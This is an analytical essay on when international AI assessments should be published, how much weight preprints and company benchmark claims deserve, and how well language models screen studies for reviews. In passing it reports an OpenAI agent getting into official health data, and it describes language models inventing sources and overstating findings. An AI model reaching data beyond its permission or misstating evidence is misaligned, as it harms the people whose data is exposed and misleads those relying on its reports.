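Giving every delegation the same report can also keep them from arguing about whose facts to use. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, describes the panel's report as shared scientific language for decision-makers. It is hard to tell how much this helped in Geneva, since nobody seems to have compared the talks with similar ones that had no shared report.

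The third benefit is attention. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 national statements during the 2026 High-Level Week. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. On 23 September, two days after the panel's brief, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The brief reached ministers while they were discussing its subject, though it can hardly have prompted the speeches or the meeting, since both take longer than two days to arrange and the breach had been public since July. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's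 field.

### The case against

How much attention an assessment gets depends on the host. France gave the Paris summit a broader focus on innovation and investment, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that discussion of the safety report ended up in a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes it as a side event while company executives took centre stage. Nineteen months later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call the ministerial meeting on AI risk. The release date was well timed in both cases, but the host's priorities made more difference.

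Twelve days is also little time to read a long report. Before the Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" document. She said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages and she hadn't finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Even if the translation came out the same day as the original, she would have had to read at least 33 pages a day to finish it.

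Short notice affects some governments more than others. More than 30 countries and organisations have nominees who comment on drafts of the safety report, so some of their officials may know the main findings months ahead. Other governments first see the text when it is published. The UN panel sent its report to every government on the same morning, which is fairer. But the full text is available only in English and French, although the design document had called for publication in all six official UN languages. A delegate who reads only Spanish could read just the executive summary, and had five days to do so.

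Publishing earlier would make the evidence older by the time of the meeting. If the UN panel had released its report six weeks before the Dialogue instead of five days, with the same publication lag, its newest evidence would have been 37 days older. Among claims with a half-life of six months, about 13% fewer would still have held when delegates met. Among claims with a half-life of 5.5 years, about 1% fewer would have. Most chapters could therefore come out well before a meeting with few more claims going out of date, and only the newest test results would need to be held back.

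When a report is timed to a summit, diplomats also end up setting its evidence cutoff. Any cutoff excludes something, but the IPCC was able to postpone its cutoff during the pandemic. Authors tied to a summit can't do that, even when important results are about to appear. When OpenAI shared its o3 results in December 2024, Bengio's team had little choice but to add a note about them.

A deadline can also affect the message. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws on two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who had worked on biodiversity assessments. One example was The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, a study of nature's monetary value. Policymakers wanted figures in euros in time for the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, and an interviewee said it was "sometimes hard to really get science behind" what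 they expected. The same interviewee thought the pressure had helped the team produce relevant messages. Early success also gave the scientists enough standing to be more open about uncertainty later.

That outcome is encouraging, but it depends on the early figures being roughly right. Sarkki and colleagues warn that policymakers can become locked into positions based on early evidence. This is a particular risk with AI because a minister may still be defending a figure from a summit speech after the next model has made it obsolete.

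The last problem is that a long time can pass after a summit before the next report. The Seoul and Paris summits were less than nine months apart, and Paris and New Delhi about a year, but a third safety report timed to the next summit would leave a gap of about sixteen months.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The standard account of what makes an assessment effective helps to compare these gains and losses. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how information reaches decision-makers in fields such as water management and fisheries. They argue that its users must see it as having three qualities:

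- **Relevance**, which they call salience: it bears on a choice the user faces, and arrives neither too early nor too late.
- **Credibility:** it meets scientific standards and comes from people the user trusts.
- **Legitimacy:** the process behind it was fair and took account of different countries' and groups' concerns.

A better-known journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), presents the same three qualities. Cash and colleagues found that each must reach a minimum level, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. Scientists produced the Global Biodiversity Assessment in the 1990s, for example, but its intended audience largely ignored it because it didn't answer the questions governments were asking. The qualities can also conflict. Letting officials help choose the questions makes an assessment more relevant, but may make readers suspect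 political influence.

The table applies this account to four ways of timing an AI assessment. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Timing | Relevance | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days before a meeting | High at the meeting, then falls | Review has to stop on time, finished or not | Favours governments that saw drafts or have many experts |
| Two or three months before | Slightly lower for fast-changing figures | Outsiders can find errors before delegates rely on the text | More governments can translate it and respond |
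| Same month every year | Depends on what is being decided then | Authors can plan a full review | No host influences the date |
| Weeks after an incident | High while the incident is in the news | Less time for checks | Critics may ask why the authors chose this incident |

The safety report came out in time for the Paris summit, but timing was only one part of being relevant. Its advisory panel had Chinese, French and American nominees, yet AI for Good, a UN platform, calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's approach to safety.

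*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on over seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management. They cared most about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and gave credibility and legitimacy much lower priority. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object that the three concepts are "hazy", which makes it hard to test whether an assessment has enough of each.

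The interviews support publishing when officials need the text, but water managers may care less about credibility because few people attack their evidence. The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts went through slow review procedures and still contained an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, so a long review doesn't guarantee accuracy. Workshop participants recalled how quickly the IPCC's opponents used the projection to attack its review process. AI assessments also have opponents with money and political interests at stake, and an error in a rushed text would be just as useful to them.

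### Were the assessments fresh when governments acted?

Governments also make choices about AI outside meetings. The table compares four government actions with the newest international assessment available when each was taken.

| Action | Newest assessment | Its age |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's AI plan, January 2025 | Interim safety report | About 8 months |
| EU's €200 billion AI investment fund, February 2025 | First full safety report | About 2 weeks |
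| UN resolution creating the scientific panel, 26 August 2025 | First full safety report | 7 months |
| Security Council meeting on AI risk, 23 September 2026 | UN panel's thematic brief | 2 days |

The UK case is the most surprising because the government that had commissioned the safety report announced its own AI plan a few weeks before publishing the report. When Kyle sent the finished report to Parliament on 29 January, he mentioned that he and the Prime Minister had set out a national AI "blueprint" earlier that month. British officials could have seen drafts, since their department ran the secretariat. A government without that access would have had to rely on the May 2024 text, which said AI could write short programs.

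A fresh assessment was available when the EU announced its fund, but there is no sign that it influenced the decision. An investment on that scale takes longer than two weeks to prepare, and RUSI describes the announcement as part of the summit's turn towards economic opportunity.

At the time of the UN resolution, the newest evidence in the safety report was almost nine months old, and the First Key Update was still seven weeks away. The delay probably did little harm, because governments were deciding whether to create a panel, and the case for one didn't depend on the latest test scores.

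The brief came out two days before the Security Council meeting. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health data, which was too late for the brief to cover. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China took opposite positions despite having the same evidence, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift "toward global governance". The center also lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among the week's developments, but the two governments had probably negotiated most of it before the brief appeared.

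Four actions are too few to establish a pattern, and none of them is a law, but the release dates allow a broader comparison. From 17 May 2024 to 21 September 2026, the newest publication by either AI body, including the Key Updates, was on average 98 days old. Counting only the four broad reports, the average was 135 days. At the five meetings in the first table, the average age of the newest assessment was at most nine days. The current timing therefore gives diplomats the freshest evidence, while a parliament or regulator that acts at another time of year has to use older evidence from the last summit.

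Organisers could narrow that gap by asking governments which decisions they expect to take in the coming year. Sarkki and colleagues recommend that scientists learn policymakers' deadlines early, share interim results and make sure officials know "who to call" for quick, reliable advice. A phone call in the week of a vote may help more than a new edition three months later, though outsiders would have no way to check the advice.

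### The calendar for 2027

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, and the UN panel's next annual report is due in time for it. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, which Fudan University traces to the resolution that created both the Dialogue and the panel. The next AI summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, announced those dates at the first Dialogue, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland wants the summit to address developing countries' participation in AI and to connect science more closely with rule-making. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government set out its broad plans in August.

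The two meetings are three to seven weeks apart. If the third safety report appears just before the summit, governments will receive two broad assessments within a few weeks and then perhaps none for most of a year. In 2026, the two reports came out five months apart.

If both bodies publish once a year, one month apart, the most recent report is 5.1 months old on average, only slightly better than the six months for a single annual report. The average falls to 3.75 months if they publish in February and May, and to three months if they publish six months apart. A third safety report in February 2027 would therefore serve most readers better than one in June, and a short Key Update could bring its fastest-changing figures up to date for the summit. The organisers would lose the publicity of launching a full edition there, but after Paris they have reason to doubt how useful that publicity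 is.

The design document for the UN panel also proposed a possible review of the panel's structure during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments could use it to consider whether the annual report should keep following the Dialogue's schedule.

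## How much weight should preprints and company results carry?

An assessment published a few weeks after its evidence cutoff can't rely mainly on peer-reviewed research, because peer review takes too long. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* cites a median of 224 days from submission to publication at general medical journals, with a range of 24 to 1,034 days. AI researchers publish more at conferences than in journals, but conference reviews take months too. If claims about AI have a half-life of six months, 43% of them would still hold after 224 days.

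The alternatives to peer-reviewed papers are preprints, which researchers make public before review, and documents that AI companies publish about their own models. Both come out quickly, and companies are often the only source on a new model because few outsiders can test it before release. But a preprint may contain mistakes that a reviewer would have caught, and a company benefits from reporting good results.

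### What the 2026 safety report cites

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,451 references, and the table sorts the first 114. References 1 to 39 all support a list of AI models, so they include unusually many company documents. The other 75 probably represent the rest of the report better, though chapters on subjects such as jobs may cite more journal articles.

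| Type of source | References 1–39 | References 40–114 | All 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, including those by companies | 20 | 41 (55%) | 61 (54%) |
| Other company documents | 15 | 4 (5%) | 19 (17%) |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 4 | 22 (29%) | 26 (23%) |
| Other, such as think-tank reports | 0 | 8 (11%) | 8 (7%) |

More than half of the references are preprints, whether or not the list of models is counted. This share somewhat overstates how much of the evidence lacked peer review, because authors often cite the preprint of a paper that has since passed review. One audit of AI training data appears twice in the sample, as a 2023 preprint and as a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

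Bengio and colleagues cite all these kinds of source. They mark a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at one. In the sample, 48 of the 114 references have an asterisk, including 29 of the preprints. The asterisk indicates a possible conflict of interest, but not a weak method. The labelling is also incomplete. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google.

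The IPCC is stricter and gives priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists. Authors may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but must check the quality of each one. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs and social media are not acceptable. The IPCC tightened these rules after an error about Himalayan glaciers, which its authors had taken from a report by the environmental group WWF.

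AI assessments could easily adopt the IPCC's order of priority, but not its ban on blogs. The ban would have excluded one of the references in the sample, the web page on which OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, which was one of the main developments of 2024.

### How preprints held up in medicine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, medical researchers posted so many preprints that others could measure how often the findings changed later. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of early preprints with those of the published papers. The conclusions changed in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes did not substantially alter what the paper found.

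Randomised trials did better. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which 119 later appeared in a journal. The preprint and journal versions differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions for 65 of the 119, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* found more frequent changes in 139 studies that had several versions. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of them. In 21%, the size of the effect changed by at least a tenth or the result gained or lost statistical significance. The sample included observational studies, and the comparisons covered successive preprints as well as published articles. A third of the changes in results came with a change in the number of participants, so some of those changes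 probably reflect new data rather than corrected mistakes.

All these comparisons leave out preprints with no later version, which may be the worst ones. Of the 152 trial preprints, 33 had not appeared in a journal. If the conclusions of all 33 were wrong, the failure rate would rise from 2% to 23%.

An unreliable preprint can distort the reviews that include it. In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues posted a preprint of a trial from Egypt in which the antiparasitic drug ivermectin appeared to cut COVID-19 deaths by about 90%. Several review teams pooled it with other trials and concluded that ivermectin saved lives. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021, after a medical student reported copied text and suspicious data. When one of the review teams excluded this trial and other doubtful ones, the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

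A single extreme study can distort a pooled result even if it has a modest weight. Suppose a faulty trial reports a 90% fall in deaths and has 15% of the weight, while all the other trials find no effect. Reviewers normally average such results on a logarithmic scale, so the pooled risk ratio would be 0.1 to the power of 0.15, or 0.71. They would therefore report that the drug cuts deaths by 29%, entirely because of the faulty trial.

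Even so, waiting for peer review would do more harm than good for the fastest-changing claims about AI. Over 224 days, 57% of claims with a half-life of six months go out of date, far more than the share of conclusions that changed in any of these studies. Among claims with a half-life of 5.5 years, 7% go out of date, about the same as the share of ordinary preprints whose conclusions changed in Brierley and colleagues' study, so assessors can prefer the reviewed version for these slower claims.

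Error rates in AI may be higher than these. Organisers of medical trials usually register their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. AI companies can choose which tests to report.

### One model, two scores

A company's result can be far from an outsider's, as it was for OpenAI's o3, which came too late for the chapters of the first safety report. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model then available scored below 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, he added that o3 could get "over 25%" internally with heavy inference scaling.

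OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its own results on 18 April. The released model scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

Three differences between the tests probably explain the gap:

- **Computing power:** OpenAI used more of it for each problem, so its figure was likely an upper bound.
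- **Model:** OpenAI said that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. The company had tested an earlier version.
- **Problems:** Epoch AI noted that it had used a newer set of 290 problems, whereas OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

Chance is not a plausible explanation. With 180 and 290 problems, the gap of 15 percentage points is about four times its standard error.

Both scores can therefore be correct. OpenAI tested its best internal version at high cost, while Epoch AI tested what customers could buy. An official who wanted to know what the public could do with AI in April 2025 needed the lower score. The higher one was more useful for planning, because the leading models reached about 25% by October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Assessors who ignored the company's claim because it hadn't been independently confirmed would have missed about ten months' warning.

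Epoch AI was also less independent than it looked. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group acknowledges that it should have been clearer that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private so that it could still test models independently.

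### Why two assessments start from different scores

The o3 case helps to explain why Bengio and colleagues gave about 10% as the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025, while the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave 19%. There was no single correct score, because it depended on which model counted and who had tested it.

| Starting point | Score | Score of 25% in October 2025, compared with the start |
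|---|---|---|
| Best model on offer in December 2024, according to OpenAI | Under 2% | More than 12 times as high |
| Safety report team's figure, close to the retest of o3 | About 10% | 2.5 times as high |
| UN panel's figure | 19% | 1.3 times as high |
| OpenAI's internal test of o3 | Over 25% | No higher |

A team that used OpenAI's announcement as its baseline would have concluded that AI made no progress on these problems in the first nine months of 2025, while one that counted only models on sale would have found a very large improvement.

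The benchmark also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and removed another five. If the old version rejected correct answers to all 128, a model that could solve 19% of the problems would have scored about 11%.

That is close to the safety report team's 10%, so the two assessments may have used different versions of the test. The UN panel published its report less than three weeks after the update and could have used corrected scores, while Bengio's team wrote eight months before the update. This is only a possible explanation, since some of the errors may not have affected the scoring. Readers could easily check it if assessments listed the model, tester, computing budget and benchmark version with each score.

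### A flood of papers

Researchers are posting preprints much faster than anyone can check them. Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server. Its volunteer moderators check whether a paper is relevant and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not peer review it.

In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that computer science review articles and position papers (which argue for an opinion) must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. According to arXiv's explanation, quoted by 404 Media, the server was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and language models had made them easy to produce. Moderators had always been able to reject such papers, and now began to do so consistently.

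The rule affects assessments because assessment writers use review articles to get an overview of a subject. At least six of the preprints in the sample from the 2026 safety report are computer science papers with "survey" in the title. Under the new rule, readers would have to wait for such papers to pass peer review or find them somewhere else. The rule probably removes many poor summaries, but it also delays good ones.

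A year later, arXiv limited submissions of every kind. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, so moderators had to restrain only a few people. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

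Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was seeing more papers of narrow scope and more "salami" papers, where researchers split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small share of authors took up much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. Earlier in 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

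Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have. She argues that researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and that rejected papers count towards their limit. Her objection matters for AI assessments because some of the most useful authors are also prolific. A group that tests every new model could reach the limit quickly, although its members could take turns submitting.

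The limit on submissions per author has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, but it cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

Other publishers are under similar pressure. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. The machine-learning conference ICLR, which peer reviews its papers, has limited submissions from newcomers and capped everyone else at 20 papers to protect the quality of reviewing. This suggests that peer review may also become a less reliable sign of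 quality.

### Grading a result

An assessment team therefore needs a way to judge results that does not depend on where they appeared. Four questions address most of the problems in the cases above. The points in the table are a matter of judgement, and a team could set them differently.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | A group with no stake in the result | A group with ties to the developer, such as funding | The developer |
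| Is the method public? | Yes, others could repeat the test | In part | No |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Another group got a similar result | Others got similar results for different models | No, or another group got a different result |
| Whose interest does the result serve? | It goes against the source's interest | Nobody's in particular | The source's own |

The team could state a result with six or more points as a finding. If a result has three to five points, the team should name the source in the same sentence as the result. A result with two or fewer points could still appear in a chapter as a claim, but should not support a headline conclusion.

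The second table grades OpenAI's announced score for o3 and several companies' conclusion in 2025 that they could not rule out that their new models would help people make biological weapons.

| Question | o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath | Companies cannot rule out help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | 0: OpenAI | 0: each company tested its own models |
| Is the method public? | 1: known benchmark, unclear settings | 1: companies described their tests only in part |
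| Has anyone repeated it? | 0: the retest used a different version | 1: companies reached similar conclusions about different models |
| Whose interest does it serve? | 0: it advertised the model | 2: it led to extra safeguards and unwelcome attention |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

Both results come from developers, and the safety report would mark both with the same asterisk. Their grades differ mainly because a company has less reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to spend money on protection. An assessment could use the second result and name the companies it came from.

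The two points for interest are open to dispute. A company that says its model might be dangerous is also telling customers that it is powerful, and strict rules can hurt smaller competitors more than the company that asks for them. If the team gave no points for interest, the total would fall to two and the result could no longer support a headline conclusion. The team should publish the points for each question as well as the total, so readers who disagree with a score can work out what difference it makes.

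Epoch AI's retest of o3 also gets four points. It loses one because OpenAI funded the benchmark and another because most of the problems are secret, although Epoch publishes its code and instructions. It gets none for repetition, but two for interest, since the result was unwelcome to OpenAI.

The scheme doesn't catch errors in a test that every group uses. Ten independent groups could have repeated the o3 test with the original FrontierMath problems and agreed closely, but the same errors would have affected all ten scores. Agreement across different tests is stronger evidence than agreement among groups using the same test, so a team might reserve the full two points for a repeat that uses new problems.

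Grading all 1,451 references this way would take too long, about nine weeks for one person at 15 minutes each. Most references support background facts, and few affect a conclusion. Grading three sources for each of 40 headline claims would take 30 hours, which even a team with a two-month lag could fit in before publication.

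## Can language models speed up the reviewing?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can screen thousands of abstracts in hours. In the best-known test, a model-based tool missed about 3% of the relevant studies, as did pairs of human screeners in an earlier trial. Nearly all the tests come from medicine, where researchers can compare a model's choices with those made in a finished review. Language models would probably save less time in an assessment of AI evidence, because most of the schedule is spent writing, reviewing and agreeing on the text.

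### What a model does at each step

| Step | What a language model can do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the search | Suggest search terms, or judge database records directly | Missing databases that it cannot reach |
| Screening titles and abstracts | Compare each abstract with the review's criteria | Rejecting a relevant study |
| Screening full texts | Do the same with the whole paper | Overlooking a detail in a long text |
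| Extracting data | Copy results and study details into a table | Leaving items out |
| Judging risk of bias | Answer a checklist about how a study was run | Taking the paper's own description on trust |
| Drafting | Summarise the included studies | Inventing a source or overstating a finding |
| Checking citations | Compare each claim with the source behind it | Approving a source that does not support the claim |

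The search is the hardest step to check, because nobody sees what it leaves out. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, the librarian Margaret Foster warns that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched", even though many tools cannot access subscription databases. This limit probably matters less for research on AI, much of which is free to read on arXiv and company websites.

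A model might also replace search terms. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with Cochrane's standard search filter at picking out randomised trials from a month of PubMed records. This method could suit AI research, where terms change quickly. A search for "inference scaling", for example, would miss papers that call it "test-time compute".

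### Measuring a screening tool

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that it rejects. Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 300 are relevant, and a tool has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It keeps 285 relevant studies and misses 15. It also keeps 970 of the 9,700 irrelevant ones, so people read 1,255 papers in full instead of screening 10,000 abstracts.

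Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide here. This tool's accuracy is about 90%, but a tool that rejected every abstract would be 97% accurate without finding any relevant studies.

Some tools rank the abstracts instead of accepting or rejecting them, and people read from the top. The usual measure of these tools is work saved over sampling at 95% recall. If a team has found 285 of the 300 relevant studies (95%) after reading 3,000 of 10,000 abstracts, it can leave the other 70% unread. Reading in random order would have left about 5% unread at the same recall, so the work saved is 65%.

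In practice the team doesn't know that there are 300 relevant studies, so it can't tell when it has reached 95%. It could check by reading a random 500 of the 7,000 remaining abstracts. But even if none of the 500 is relevant, up to about 40 relevant studies could plausibly remain among the 7,000, so recall could be as low as 88%.

An estimate of the work saved therefore means little without the tool's sensitivity. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI-assisted screening may have cut workloads by "roughly 60%" in some research settings. The report's summary doesn't give the number of relevant studies the tools missed.

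### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto led the best-known test, of a workflow called otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) first compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 search results from five finished reviews. A study counted as relevant if the original reviewers had kept it after reading the full text. The extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies.

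| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then had otto-SR repeat and update a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, with 146,276 search results. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have come out after the original searches. Two people checked the output before the team recalculated the results. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one review lost one.

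In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao reported that the 12 reviews took two days, compared with roughly 12 work-years by traditional methods, and called the performance "superhuman". The preprint's revised abstract drops that word and mentions the human checks, which the two days probably don't include.

The human baseline in Cao's test also looks weak. The researchers in that test missed 18% of relevant studies, whereas pairs of volunteers in Gartlehner's 2020 trial missed 3%, about the same as otto-SR. The figures are only roughly comparable because the tests used different material and different stages of screening. Still, otto-SR seems to work about as well as a careful pair of people, which would be very useful at that speed.

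Justin Clark of Bond University objected that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", as Price (2025) reports from *Nature*. Otto-SR did not design the review, search for studies, analyse the data or write up the results. The revised preprint adds a third task, judging risk of bias. Agreement with the reference judgements was 0.98 and 0.95 on two checklists and 0.74 on a third (1 would be perfect). Clark expected software to add new studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought it would be longer before software could produce a whole review from scratch.

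Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that the team had not publicly released the tool as of 2026, and that the tool uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed.

### Other tests of screening and extraction

Results vary between models and between reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, published in 2026, reports tests of three older models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and reduced the screening work by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved more work but missed 11% to 23% of the relevant studies.

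The five reviews had only 20 to 70 eligible studies each, so even perfect scores are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that misses one relevant study in seven on average would still find all 20 studies in the smallest review about once in twenty tries.

Teams could save time safely if a model's confidence scores showed which of its decisions were doubtful, because people would then need to check only those. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested this by asking models for a confidence score with each decision. In a review with 821 abstracts, several models found most of the relevant studies but let through many irrelevant ones, and their confidence scores were a poor guide to whether they were right. Adding a second model to criticise the first made the scores much more reliable but only modestly increased the share of relevant studies found.

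The most realistic test of data extraction took place in six ongoing reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by people alone with data extracted by versions of Claude and then checked by a person. It covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies.

| | AI, then a human check | People only |
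|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The gain in accuracy was small, but the models used are now several generations old.

In both groups, the most common mistake was leaving something out. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) reports the same pattern in models working alone. Most of what they extracted was correct, but they omitted key information. Instructions tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%. Omissions are hard for a human checker to catch, because the checker can confirm every number in a table without noticing that one is missing.

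Some impressive results come from easy tasks. In *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, Challener and O'Horo (2026) criticise a trial that reported perfect extraction by OpenAI's o3. The model had filled in fields such as time, place and category from the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The fields did not include effect sizes, which a meta-analysis needs.

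### Tests of models that are already old

Studies of these tools go out of date just as other evidence on AI does. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that most published tests used outdated models, but its own models were about nine months old when it came out in April 2026. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same month, on 165 articles from a single review. There seems to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably miss fewer studies than the ones above, but how many fewer can't be estimated from the older figures.

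A team that wants to use a new model therefore has to test it on its own material. To show with 95% confidence that the model finds at least 95% of relevant studies, the model must find all of 59 studies already known to be relevant. If 3% of abstracts are relevant, people must first screen about 2,000 abstracts to find those 59. That is a fifth of the screening in the example with 10,000 abstracts, and all of it in a small review.

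In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes that current tools need long training for both the software and its users, and that so far each review has taken longer than it would have by hand. Training time should matter less for a team that repeats the same search every month, since it can reuse most of the set-up.

Cochrane is now running a larger trial of two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a plan for 10 to 15 review updates in which people alone, people assisted by AI, and AI alone do the same tasks. Researchers will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the results change. Cochrane expected results in the second half of 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December.

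Cochrane will drop a tool whose sensitivity in data extraction is below 90%. The AI-assisted method in Gartlehner's 2025 study would have narrowly failed, with 89.4%, and people working alone would also have failed, with 86.5%. The limit reflects what reviewers expect of a tool, which seems to be more than people achieve themselves.

### Invented sources and shared mistakes

Invented references are the best-known failure, and they have appeared in prominent publications. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, describes AI hallucinations (invented statements or sources) in a report by the consulting firm KPMG. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases in which errors in AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments after appearing in official or quasi-official documents. Invented references are fairly easy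 to catch because a search for the source finds nothing. A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch because someone has to read the paper.

Using several models doesn't always help. If two models each miss 5% of relevant studies independently, a team that keeps every study chosen by either one will miss only 0.25%. With the 300 relevant studies in the earlier example, it would probably miss one at most. But if both models reject the same vaguely worded abstracts, the team will still miss 15. Models trained on much the same text could easily miss the same studies, so adding a second model helps less than you would expect from its own score.

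According to The New Republic, several studies found that a model asked the same question at different times can choose different studies and reach different results. This undermines the main reason for writing down a method, which is to let another team repeat it.

Language models can also introduce subtle errors when they summarise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that models can present hallucinations as facts, and that users often mistake confident language for reliability. In an assessment, an error could be as small as changing "two laboratory studies suggest" to "research shows". People make this mistake too. The distinctions in the Key Updates' account of why three companies had added safeguards were lost within six weeks as people repeated it.

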